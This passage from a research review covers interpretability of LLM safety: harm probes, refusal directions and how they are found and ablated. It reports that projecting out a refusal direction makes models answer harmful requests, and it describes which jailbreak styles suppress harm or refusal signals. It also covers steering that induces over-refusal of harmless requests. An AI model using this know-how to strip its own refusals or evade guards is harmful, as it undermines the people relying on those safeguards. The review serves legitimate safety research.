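He et al., some of whom worked on the Claude probe, report that streaming probes still raise false alarms over technical terms, even with plenty of harmless science in the training data, because a few high-scoring tokens can determine the result. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text and penalises isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised recall by about 36% relative to earlier streaming probes. It only partly fixes the problem, because the windows overlap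 and one very high-scoring token can raise all eight. The probe also still has trouble with long expert conversations full of technical terms.

Evidence also suggests that probes detect more than the words on the page. He and colleagues tested a probe on text written in several letter-level codes. Before the chat model learned to read the codes, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Afterward, the same probe reached up to 0.99 without being retrained. The letters hadn't changed, so the probe was using something the model had worked out.

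In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes and a word-frequency classifier on prompts from an outside source. The probes had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, and the word-frequency classifier had 0.607. Word counting may match a probe on familiar data, as it did for Wang, Wei and colleagues, but it transferred much worse here.

Neither result shows that probes detect intent. A chat model represents related words in similar ways, so a probe that detected only the topic of weapons would also work on decoded text and unfamiliar wording. It would flag a historian asking about bombs as readily as someone trying to build one. To separate topic from intent, researchers need to test probes on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic, and the evidence for probes is weakest on such prompts.

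### Following harm through the layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, argue that a detector should look at how a signal develops from layer to layer. Their detector, HERALD, has a separate harm direction for each layer l:

v_l ∝ S_l⁻¹ (μ_harm − μ_safe)

The part in brackets is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. Multiplying by S_l⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which prompts with the same label vary a lot. HERALD then measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with v_l at each layer, on a scale from −1 to 1. It summarises these values in seven numbers, such as the final value, how steadily the values rise across layers and the layer at which they first pass a threshold. A network with 288 parameters uses the seven numbers to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless.

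The path tends to rise through the layers for harmful prompts, while for harmless ones it stays flat or wavers. With activations from the chat model OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged an F1 of 89.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, the best of four guard models. With the other three chat models, it averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, below Llama Guard 3. According to the paper's text, HERALD beat all four guard models on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, with every chat model, but the results table supports this only for OLMo2.

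The path itself adds little. For OLMo2, the final layer's value alone gave an F1 of 87.8. Replacing the harm directions with random ones gave 79.9, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on having found a direction for harm.

HERALD uses only the last token, so its rising path runs through the layers of the network, not through the text. This weakens Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation that the path rises because disguised requests reveal their purpose gradually. In Llama, disguised requests passed the threshold at layer 7 on average, and direct harmful requests only at layer 14. If early layers mostly represent the surface of a text, as they assume, HERALD may be detecting the style of a disguise before the model represents the purpose of the request.

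In a causal test, removing the harm direction at one middle layer of Llama lowered refusals on 200 disguised requests from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at an early or late layer had a much smaller effect. The direction therefore influences what the model does, which a probe's accuracy can't show. The test doesn't show whether the direction represents harmful intent or something that usually accompanies it, and the paper doesn't report removing a random direction as a control.

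### Why the results differ

Training data probably explains the disagreement more than anything else does. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests and attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Similar tests on three other models gave losses of up to 16.5 points. These losses are real, but far smaller than the collapse in *False Sense of Security*.

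Both studies tested probes on HarmBench with the same chat model. In one, probes trained on two datasets caught 7.5% or 29% of the prompts, depending on which harmful dataset was used in training. Fomin's probe, trained on everything except HarmBench, caught 43%, or 65% when it read a slightly later token. Broader training helps, but even the best result missed about a third of plainly harmful requests, which isn't good enough for a guardrail.

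Some of the remaining gap comes from the datasets. After Fomin merged two similar ones for testing, 11 of the 17 datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time.

The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast. Wang, Wei and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. If every score in a new dataset is a little lower, recall can fall to zero even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. AUROC depends only on the order of scores, so this shift doesn't affect it.

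HERALD's results also depend on its training data. With Llama, its F1 on XSTest was 93.7 after training on WildGuardMix and 83.8 after training on Aegis. The higher score may be inflated, because Tasawong and colleagues found that the safe prompts in XSTest have almost the same vocabulary as WildGuard's safe training prompts.

Contrast pairs are the most promising remedy in principle because they make vocabulary useless as a cue, but the pilot study is the only evidence on them. The harmless science in Claude's training data is a looser form of the same idea, and it didn't remove the false alarms.

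The choice of layer matters less. Wang, Wei and colleagues found severe failures in the first, middle and last layers. Using all layers raised HERALD's F1 by only 0.8 to 1.3 points over the best single layer, though it noticeably helped the Claude probe.

Which tokens a probe reads may matter more. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that probes on the final token miss many disguised requests even though signs of harm are visible at earlier tokens. Taking the highest score from any token flags too many safe prompts. Modeling how the signal changes along the prompt caught many of the missed requests with a smaller increase in false positives.

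### Detectors built from named features

A probe's weights are hard to interpret because each number in an activation can help represent many things. Some researchers therefore build detectors on sparse autoencoder features, hoping to explain a verdict with reasons such as "this text activated the violence feature".

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do this for a guard model, Qwen3Guard, so that it can stop a harmful answer while a chat model is still writing it. They run the guard model on labelled examples and score each feature j by how well it separates the two groups:

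s_j = (average on unsafe − average on safe) ÷ (spread on unsafe + spread on safe)

If a feature averages 2.0 on unsafe examples and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, its score s_j is (2.0 − 0.5) ÷ (1.0 + 0.5) = 1. NExT-Guard keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At every token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

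Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but labelled examples determine both the features and their weights, so it is essentially a linear probe with sparse inputs. On prompts, it averaged an F1 of 90.8, against 84.4 for the best rival that monitors text as it arrives. On responses, it averaged 84.3 against 77.0, but that lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, one of three benchmarks. Features from a shallow layer scored about 20 points lower than those from a middle layer, which suggests that the useful features represent more than individual words.

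NExT-Guard's total is a sum, so an engineer can see exactly how much each feature contributed to the verdict. This breakdown is faithful by construction, but what each feature stands for is much less certain. The paper's evidence consists of plots showing how well features pick out categories such as violence, and examples where features activate on the expected words. Fang and colleagues describe the features as faithful to the risky text, but they report no test in which a feature changes when the text's intent changes and its vocabulary stays the same.

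The names are even less reliable in *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), also known as ConceptGuard, which is built on a small Llama model. Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on harmful prompts and kept the 473 features that were active enough. With help from GPT-4.1, they sorted these into 339 that responded to filler and 134 "rich" ones that responded to meaningful words. Logical rules then decide what to block. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight rich features are strongly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of harmless ones.

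That rule is easy to read, but it explains little about why a prompt was harmful. Every rich feature responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of the 134 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The features also come from the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into meanings. And because they were chosen without using harmless prompts, a "rich" feature may simply respond to any meaningful word. When a single active feature was enough to block a prompt, the detector blocked 91% of harmless prompts.

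Fomin tests whether a feature's role in a detector is genuine by leaving one dataset out of training and measuring how much of the feature's weight remains. For example, if the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its retention is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which means that most of the feature's influence came from that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features were dataset shortcuts, such as features for email formatting. The detectors also performed worse than ordinary probes on unseen datasets, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.912 for the probes.

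Fomin suggests multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention before showing the explanation, so that shortcuts move down the list. This changed the order of the top 20 features for about 98% of prompts. But the detector still uses the original weights. If email formatting caused a false positive, the reweighted list could hide the real cause behind features with higher retention. An engineer trying to fix the error would be better off with the original list, with low-retention features marked as suspect.

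## Is refusal in a chat model controlled by a single direction?

Mohammad and Bayazıt made a Llama model refuse less often by removing one direction at one layer, but an older experiment had a much larger effect. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that affected refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since found many other directions with the same two effects, so they now disagree about what such a direction is.

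### Finding and testing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from four datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, a method known as difference-in-means:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They repeated this at every layer and for each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's request, by which point the model has read the whole request but hasn't started its answer. From these candidates, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on 32 more prompts of each kind without changing much else.

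They then tested the direction by adding it to activations and by projecting it out of them:

addition: x′ = x + r

projection: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and x · r̂ measures how far the activation x extends in that direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

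A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along r̂. Adding r moves it to (5, 5) and raises the component to 7, a little above the harmful average of 6.2. A harmful request at (7, 1) has a component of 5. Projection moves it to (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3) and lowers the component to zero, below the harmless average of 1.2.

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer but projected it out at every layer, and they applied each intervention to all tokens. Without either intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests and few of 100 harmless ones. Projecting the direction out sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health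 benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but other directions could also fit that description. If a signal passes through several relays, breaking any one of them stops it, so each relay is necessary. The researchers also chose each direction for its control over refusal. That control is real, since they tested it on new prompts, but the result shows only that at least one such direction exists.

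It is also unclear what the direction represents. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so r could partly reflect differences in topic or phrasing, as some of the probes in *False Sense of Security* did. It could also mix refusal with harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes harmfulness as having a separate direction.

### Cones of refusal directions

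Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged.

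The new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions or better, with fewer side effects. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the average drop in score was about 40% smaller with the new directions. So the difference-in-means direction contained something that affects truthfulness and isn't needed to control refusal.

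Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions. A refusal cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every r in the cone has to control refusal. A one-dimensional cone is just a single direction. A two-dimensional one is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. It contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂, because subtracting b₂ would work against refusal.

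Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. To test each cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and removed them one at a time. The weakest directions had much less effect in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. For Gemma 2 2B, cones with more than four dimensions performed markedly worse.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers may mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

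- removing u doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and v, and
- removing v doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and u.

They added this condition to the training and still found several directions that affected refusal more than a random direction, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions have partly different effects. But the researchers trained all of them towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

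Directions that look very different can also act through the same parts of a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three refusal directions in each of two small models, one from difference-in-means and two from training. Their cosine similarities were 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers traced each direction's effect through the connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output, and found that roughly a tenth of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of that effect.

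These sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found with one direction also worked for the other two. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. The three directions therefore seem to act through the same later computation. However, Cheng and colleagues traced only the effects of changing an activation, and a model's ordinary refusals might use different connections. They also didn't test directions chosen to be independent.

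### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusing requests for hate speech or help with crime. Others involved requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. They computed one direction from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

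The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. Joad and colleagues steered three models by adding these directions to change the models' behaviour, and most of the directions had almost the same effect. They chose 200 test prompts, half that the model should refuse and half harmless, so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Each cell below gives the share of prompts refused among those the model should refuse, then the share refused among harmless ones.

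| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| XSTest | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Steering raised both rates together, so the models became more reluctant but no better at telling the two groups apart. The match between directions is less impressive than it looks, because all directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering, and report that the directions unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually but followed the same trade-off. The direction from incomplete requests is an exception, as it hardly affected Qwen.

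The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave a less clear result. Removing the direction for any one kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set in Gemma and at most 39% in Llama. In Qwen, it reversed between about 1% and 74%, depending on the kind. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

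Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that the different kinds of refusal share a core. It also partly supports the claim their title disputes, that a single direction controls refusal, because the mixed direction is still a single direction. Mixing many kinds of prompt probably cancels out their differences and leaves what they have in common. Joad and colleagues also say that removing a general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed test, where the same direction reversed only 2% of Gemma's refusals.

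### Shared and specific features

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered:

separation = share of refused prompts with the feature active − share of answered prompts with the feature active

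A feature that is active on 80% of refused prompts and 5% of answered ones scores 0.75. For each kind of refusal, they took the ten highest-scoring features and steered with the average of their directions. This also made the models refuse more, whereas steering with random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

Some high-scoring features recurred across all kinds of refusal, while others, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Joad and colleagues conclude that each refusal direction combines a shared core with a part specific to that direction, which influences the wording.

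For example, suppose every refusal direction has length 1 and a component of 0.7 along their shared core, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. But adding any one of them to an activation moves it the same distance, 0.7, along the core.

Some results don't fit this picture well. When Joad and colleagues steered Llama with the features for help with crime, it refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of the prompts it should refuse. The names of the core features are also uncertain. A language model supplied them, and described some features as being about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

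### Backup features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that refusal depends on. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they took the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and kept only those that mattered most. Removing these features made Llama 3.1 8B answer 70% of the prompts and Gemma 2 2B answer 33%. Removing the same number of random active features made Llama answer none of the prompts and Gemma answer five.

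When the model refused normally, 77 of the 110 features found in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 found in Gemma were inactive. The inactive features still seemed to matter, because when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active ones, the number of prompts answered fell from about 600 to 372 for Llama and from about 280 to 103 for Gemma. They conclude that removing some features switches on others that take over, and they call these "hydra" features.

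If so, it might help explain why removing a single direction works so well. Prakash and colleagues chose these features because they align with the refusal direction, so projecting that direction out at every layer should weaken both the active features and their backups.

These features may not all be backups for refusal, though. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features became active after the removal, and about 97% of those became active on the marker that opens every text. In this type of model, a token can't receive information from later tokens, so activity on the opening marker can't be a response to what the user asked. It may be a side effect of the removal. However, when Prakash and colleagues strengthened such features in Gemma and asked about meditation, the model called it potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to answer. The same test on Llama produced mostly garbled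 text.

The features are also hard to interpret. Prakash and colleagues sorted them into categories of harm by which prompts activated them, but these labels agreed with people's judgements only 13% of the time. Many features had descriptions about programming or punctuation. The paper also cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. We therefore shouldn't treat 110 or 2,538 as the actual number of parts refusal has.

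### Safety, ambiguity and missing knowledge

A model may also refuse because it lacks the information to answer or because the question is unclear. If the refusal direction were specific to safety, changing it should have little effect on these other refusals. Three studies from 2026 tested this, and all found some overlap between safety refusals and the other kinds.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. They built pairs of prompts that share a template, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, directions computed from 64 such pairs controlled the model's behaviour better than directions from unrelated datasets, which supports the worry about Arditi and colleagues' data. But the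 safety pairs still differed in topic, as in one example that pairs picking a lock with planning meals for the week.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched their prompts more closely in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They used 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on a single topic. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something unsafe, and each of these has a similar version that the model should answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of unanswerable question into one "abstention direction" and compared it with the refusal direction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*.

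| Study | Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge and safety | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Unanswerable questions and safety | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge and safety | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.16 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and safety | 0.09 |

Differences in method probably explain much of this variation. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all their models declined or answered as intended, so their directions compare declining with answering. Itai and colleagues compared prompts that a model *should* treat differently, but a model doesn't always do so. In one of their examples, Qwen confidently answered an ambiguous question. They also compared directions from different layers, whereas Son and colleagues reported the layer with the closest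 match. Even the smallest of these values is larger than we'd expect from random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space.

Steering shows that the overlap has practical effects. When Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, which they had computed without any harmful prompts, three models answered between 72% and 100% of 100 harmful requests that they otherwise almost always refused. Removing the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the refusal direction weakened this effect in two models but hardly changed it in Llama, where the share of requests answered went from 88% to 87%. Itai and colleagues found the reverse effect. After they subtracted the safety direction, Qwen made up the name of an actress when asked about a character who doesn't exist.

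The two directions nevertheless produce different refusals. Lim and colleagues asked Gemma who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When they added the abstention direction, Gemma said it was a trick question and that neither man had children. When they added the refusal direction, it declined, saying the answer would be "sexually suggestive".

Son and colleagues suggest that a model first determines that it will refuse and then, mostly in its last layers, determines the reason. Consistent with this, the parts specific to knowledge or safety refusals separated sharply only near the end of the network. They also found that a probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance. They take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on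 the shared part. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which wouldn't help it identify safety refusals.

### Training a model to have several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that any extra refusal directions in ordinary models don't provide a working backup. In four models, removing the difference-in-means direction alone made harmful answers far more common. They call this "fail-open" because the model defaults to answering when part of the refusal mechanism fails.

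They tried to train models to have a backup way of refusing. In each round, they found a refusal direction, projected it out together with all earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. A second training goal kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. They ran up to ten rounds on each of five models.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. For comparison, another version's training removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Removing its ten directions raised the rate to 97%. Training can therefore produce refusals that survive the loss of several directions. However, the test removed the same directions as the training, so the 1% result doesn't rule out some other direction on which refusal depends.

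In the finished model, the first five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests, and the last five were barely active. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a linear direction can't capture. When they tested six types of attack, each weakened some of the first five directions, but none suppressed all of them.

The next table gives the average success rate of the six attacks and the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered, before and after training.

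| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

Over-blocking increased in four of the five models, and these figures may understate it because the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. Redundancy also may not be why so few attacks succeeded. A rival method, which trains models to resist disturbances to their activations without building up separate directions, let through 2.1% of attacks on average. Coalson and Hong's method let through 1.6%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing two versions of their own method gives better evidence for redundancy. On Gemma 2 2B, removing all earlier directions during training led to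 about a fifth as many successful attacks as removing only the newest one.

### What "mediated by a single direction" can mean

In many open models, changing one direction is enough to turn most refusals on or off. But the choice of direction matters, since most of the directions that Joad and colleagues computed from a single kind of refusal had little effect when removed. Whether one direction controls refusal also depends on how the model was trained, as Coalson and Hong's models show.

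A single direction almost certainly doesn't account for the whole mechanism of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that affect refusal and are largely independent of the first, and a single direction doesn't explain what determines the grounds on which a model refuses. The direction also may not be specific to safety. Lim and colleagues' results would also fit a direction that reflects a general tendency to hold back, and they say their experiments can't settle this.

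The phrase "single direction" works best as a summary, because the component along r̂ combines the effects of many features into one number. That number can help predict whether a model will refuse, but it is much less useful for explaining why. If a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, an engineer might see that the number was high but would still need to find out which words or features raised it.

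The summary may also not apply to every model. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the later studies used models with 14 billion or fewer. All the studies used open models because the experiments require access to activations. They therefore provide no direct evidence about the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

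## Does a model that fails to refuse still recognise the harm?

When a model answers a harmful request, the two main explanations are that it didn't recognise the request as harmful, or that it recognised the harm but this didn't lead to a refusal. A low value along the model's refusal direction doesn't show which explanation is correct.

If the model failed to recognise the harm, the request should produce activations like those of harmless requests. If it recognised the harm but answered anyway, something in the activations should still mark the request as harmful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that a model that doesn't represent harm needs further training, while one that represents harm but doesn't act on it may only need recalibrating. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two cases, as *Refusing Everything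 Looks Safe* (2026) points out, so researchers have to look inside the model.

### Two tokens, two directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. At both points, the model has read the full request.

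They averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the answered harmless requests. Activations therefore seem to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt.

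The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

Some of this separation may come from how chat models work. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied the token at the boundary between prompt and answer in four chat models. Activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens within the text. Reblitz-Richardson argues that it is therefore unsurprising to find a direction for content nearly perpendicular to a direction for the decision.

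Measuring harm at the last token of an instruction is also risky. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in 71 of 75 training runs, the readings from such a direction depended mainly on what that token was. If harmful and harmless instructions tend to end differently, the direction may partly measure the ending rather than the harm.

### Asking the model about harm

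Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Both subtracting the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

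The results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, because a direction that only produced refusals shouldn't have made the model say "Certainly".

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake as a sign that the model's judgement stayed the same. But the bomb example suggests that the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, so the answer about the cake might have been "No" even if the judgement had changed. A reader of the researchers' online post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The reply was that the direction mainly produces words that express refusal, and that the choice of words depends on the context.

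### Harm signals during a miss

Zhao and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The refusal signal was generally low for these prompts, but the harm signal remained high for some of them. They built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harm signal. On persuasion prompts that had made Qwen2 comply, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. So the model's activations still marked most of these requests as harmful, though the model may have failed to recognise the harm in the rest.

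The type of disguise makes a difference. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three types of prompt that had succeeded:

| Type of prompt | Harm signal before answering | Refusal signal before answering | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewords the request | Low | High | High |
| Presents the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

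The first row fits a model that recognises the harm but doesn't act on it, and the third fits a model that doesn't recognise the harm. The second row fits neither explanation well, because the refusal signal was high and the model answered anyway.

Chua and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. This may be too strong, because they computed the direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. A high value could just reflect the topic or style of the model's text.

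They then trained models to have both signals on harmful prompts. For each such prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the harm and refusal directions, and m is the level they should reach. If m were 0.5, a harmful prompt with a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all of it because p_ref is below m. On harmless prompts, training penalises positive values instead. The same method applies to tokens in the answer.

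In Llama, the average success rate of four types of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. For requests presented as code, however, attack success fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts produce little harm signal for the training to strengthen. This supports the idea that models that fail to recognise harm need a different remedy.

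But the penalty raises each signal separately rather than linking them, so the training could also improve recognition. The success rate of reworded requests, which had a low harm signal before training, fell from 47% to 6%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it slightly further, to 4.7%, but made the model refuse 23.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

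If recognition and refusal are separate steps, different parts of the network might carry them out. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) looked for these parts in six chat models.

To find heads that detect harm, they used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" and the same request with "model" instead. They measured how much attention each head gives to that word from the final token of the prompt:

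detection score = attention to the word in the harmful prompt − attention to the word in the neutral prompt

A head that gives 30% of its attention to "bomb" and 5% to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair. Chu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over many pairs and called the highest-scoring heads "harmful detection heads".

To find refusal heads, they took the average activation at each layer during answers to the harmful prompts, which the model typically refused, and subtracted the average during helpful answers. Refusal heads are those whose outputs add most to the activation along the resulting direction. Chu and colleagues used the same test to find individual neurons, which they call safety neurons.

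Setting the detection heads' outputs to zero reduced the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random heads had little effect. Chu and colleagues then used activation patching to copy the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral prompts in each pair. In five models, copying neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and copying harmful outputs into the neutral run closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%. So most of these models have a path from detection heads to refusal heads, but much of the signal must take other routes.

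Chu and colleagues also permanently strengthened these parts. They doubled the outputs of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads, and in some models multiplied the outputs of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. Against attacks optimised for the edited models, the average share of safe responses rose from 43% to about 70%. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about two points on average, although Qwen2.5 lost almost eight points on one of them.

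The edit also made five of the six models refuse more harmless requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look risky, their refusal rates rose by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points, with Mistral's rising from 31.6% to 48.3%. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal and say that the edit sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but increases of this size suggest that the models also became more reluctant in general.

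The method also cannot establish that "harmful detection heads" detect harm, because a head that attends to alarming words would score high whether or not the request was harmful. A probe can likewise learn vocabulary instead of intent.

The edit can't show where misses come from either, because a stronger refusal step can compensate for weak detection. A more direct test would compare the detection heads' activity on disguised requests that a model refused with their activity on similar requests that it answered.

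### The same request in another language

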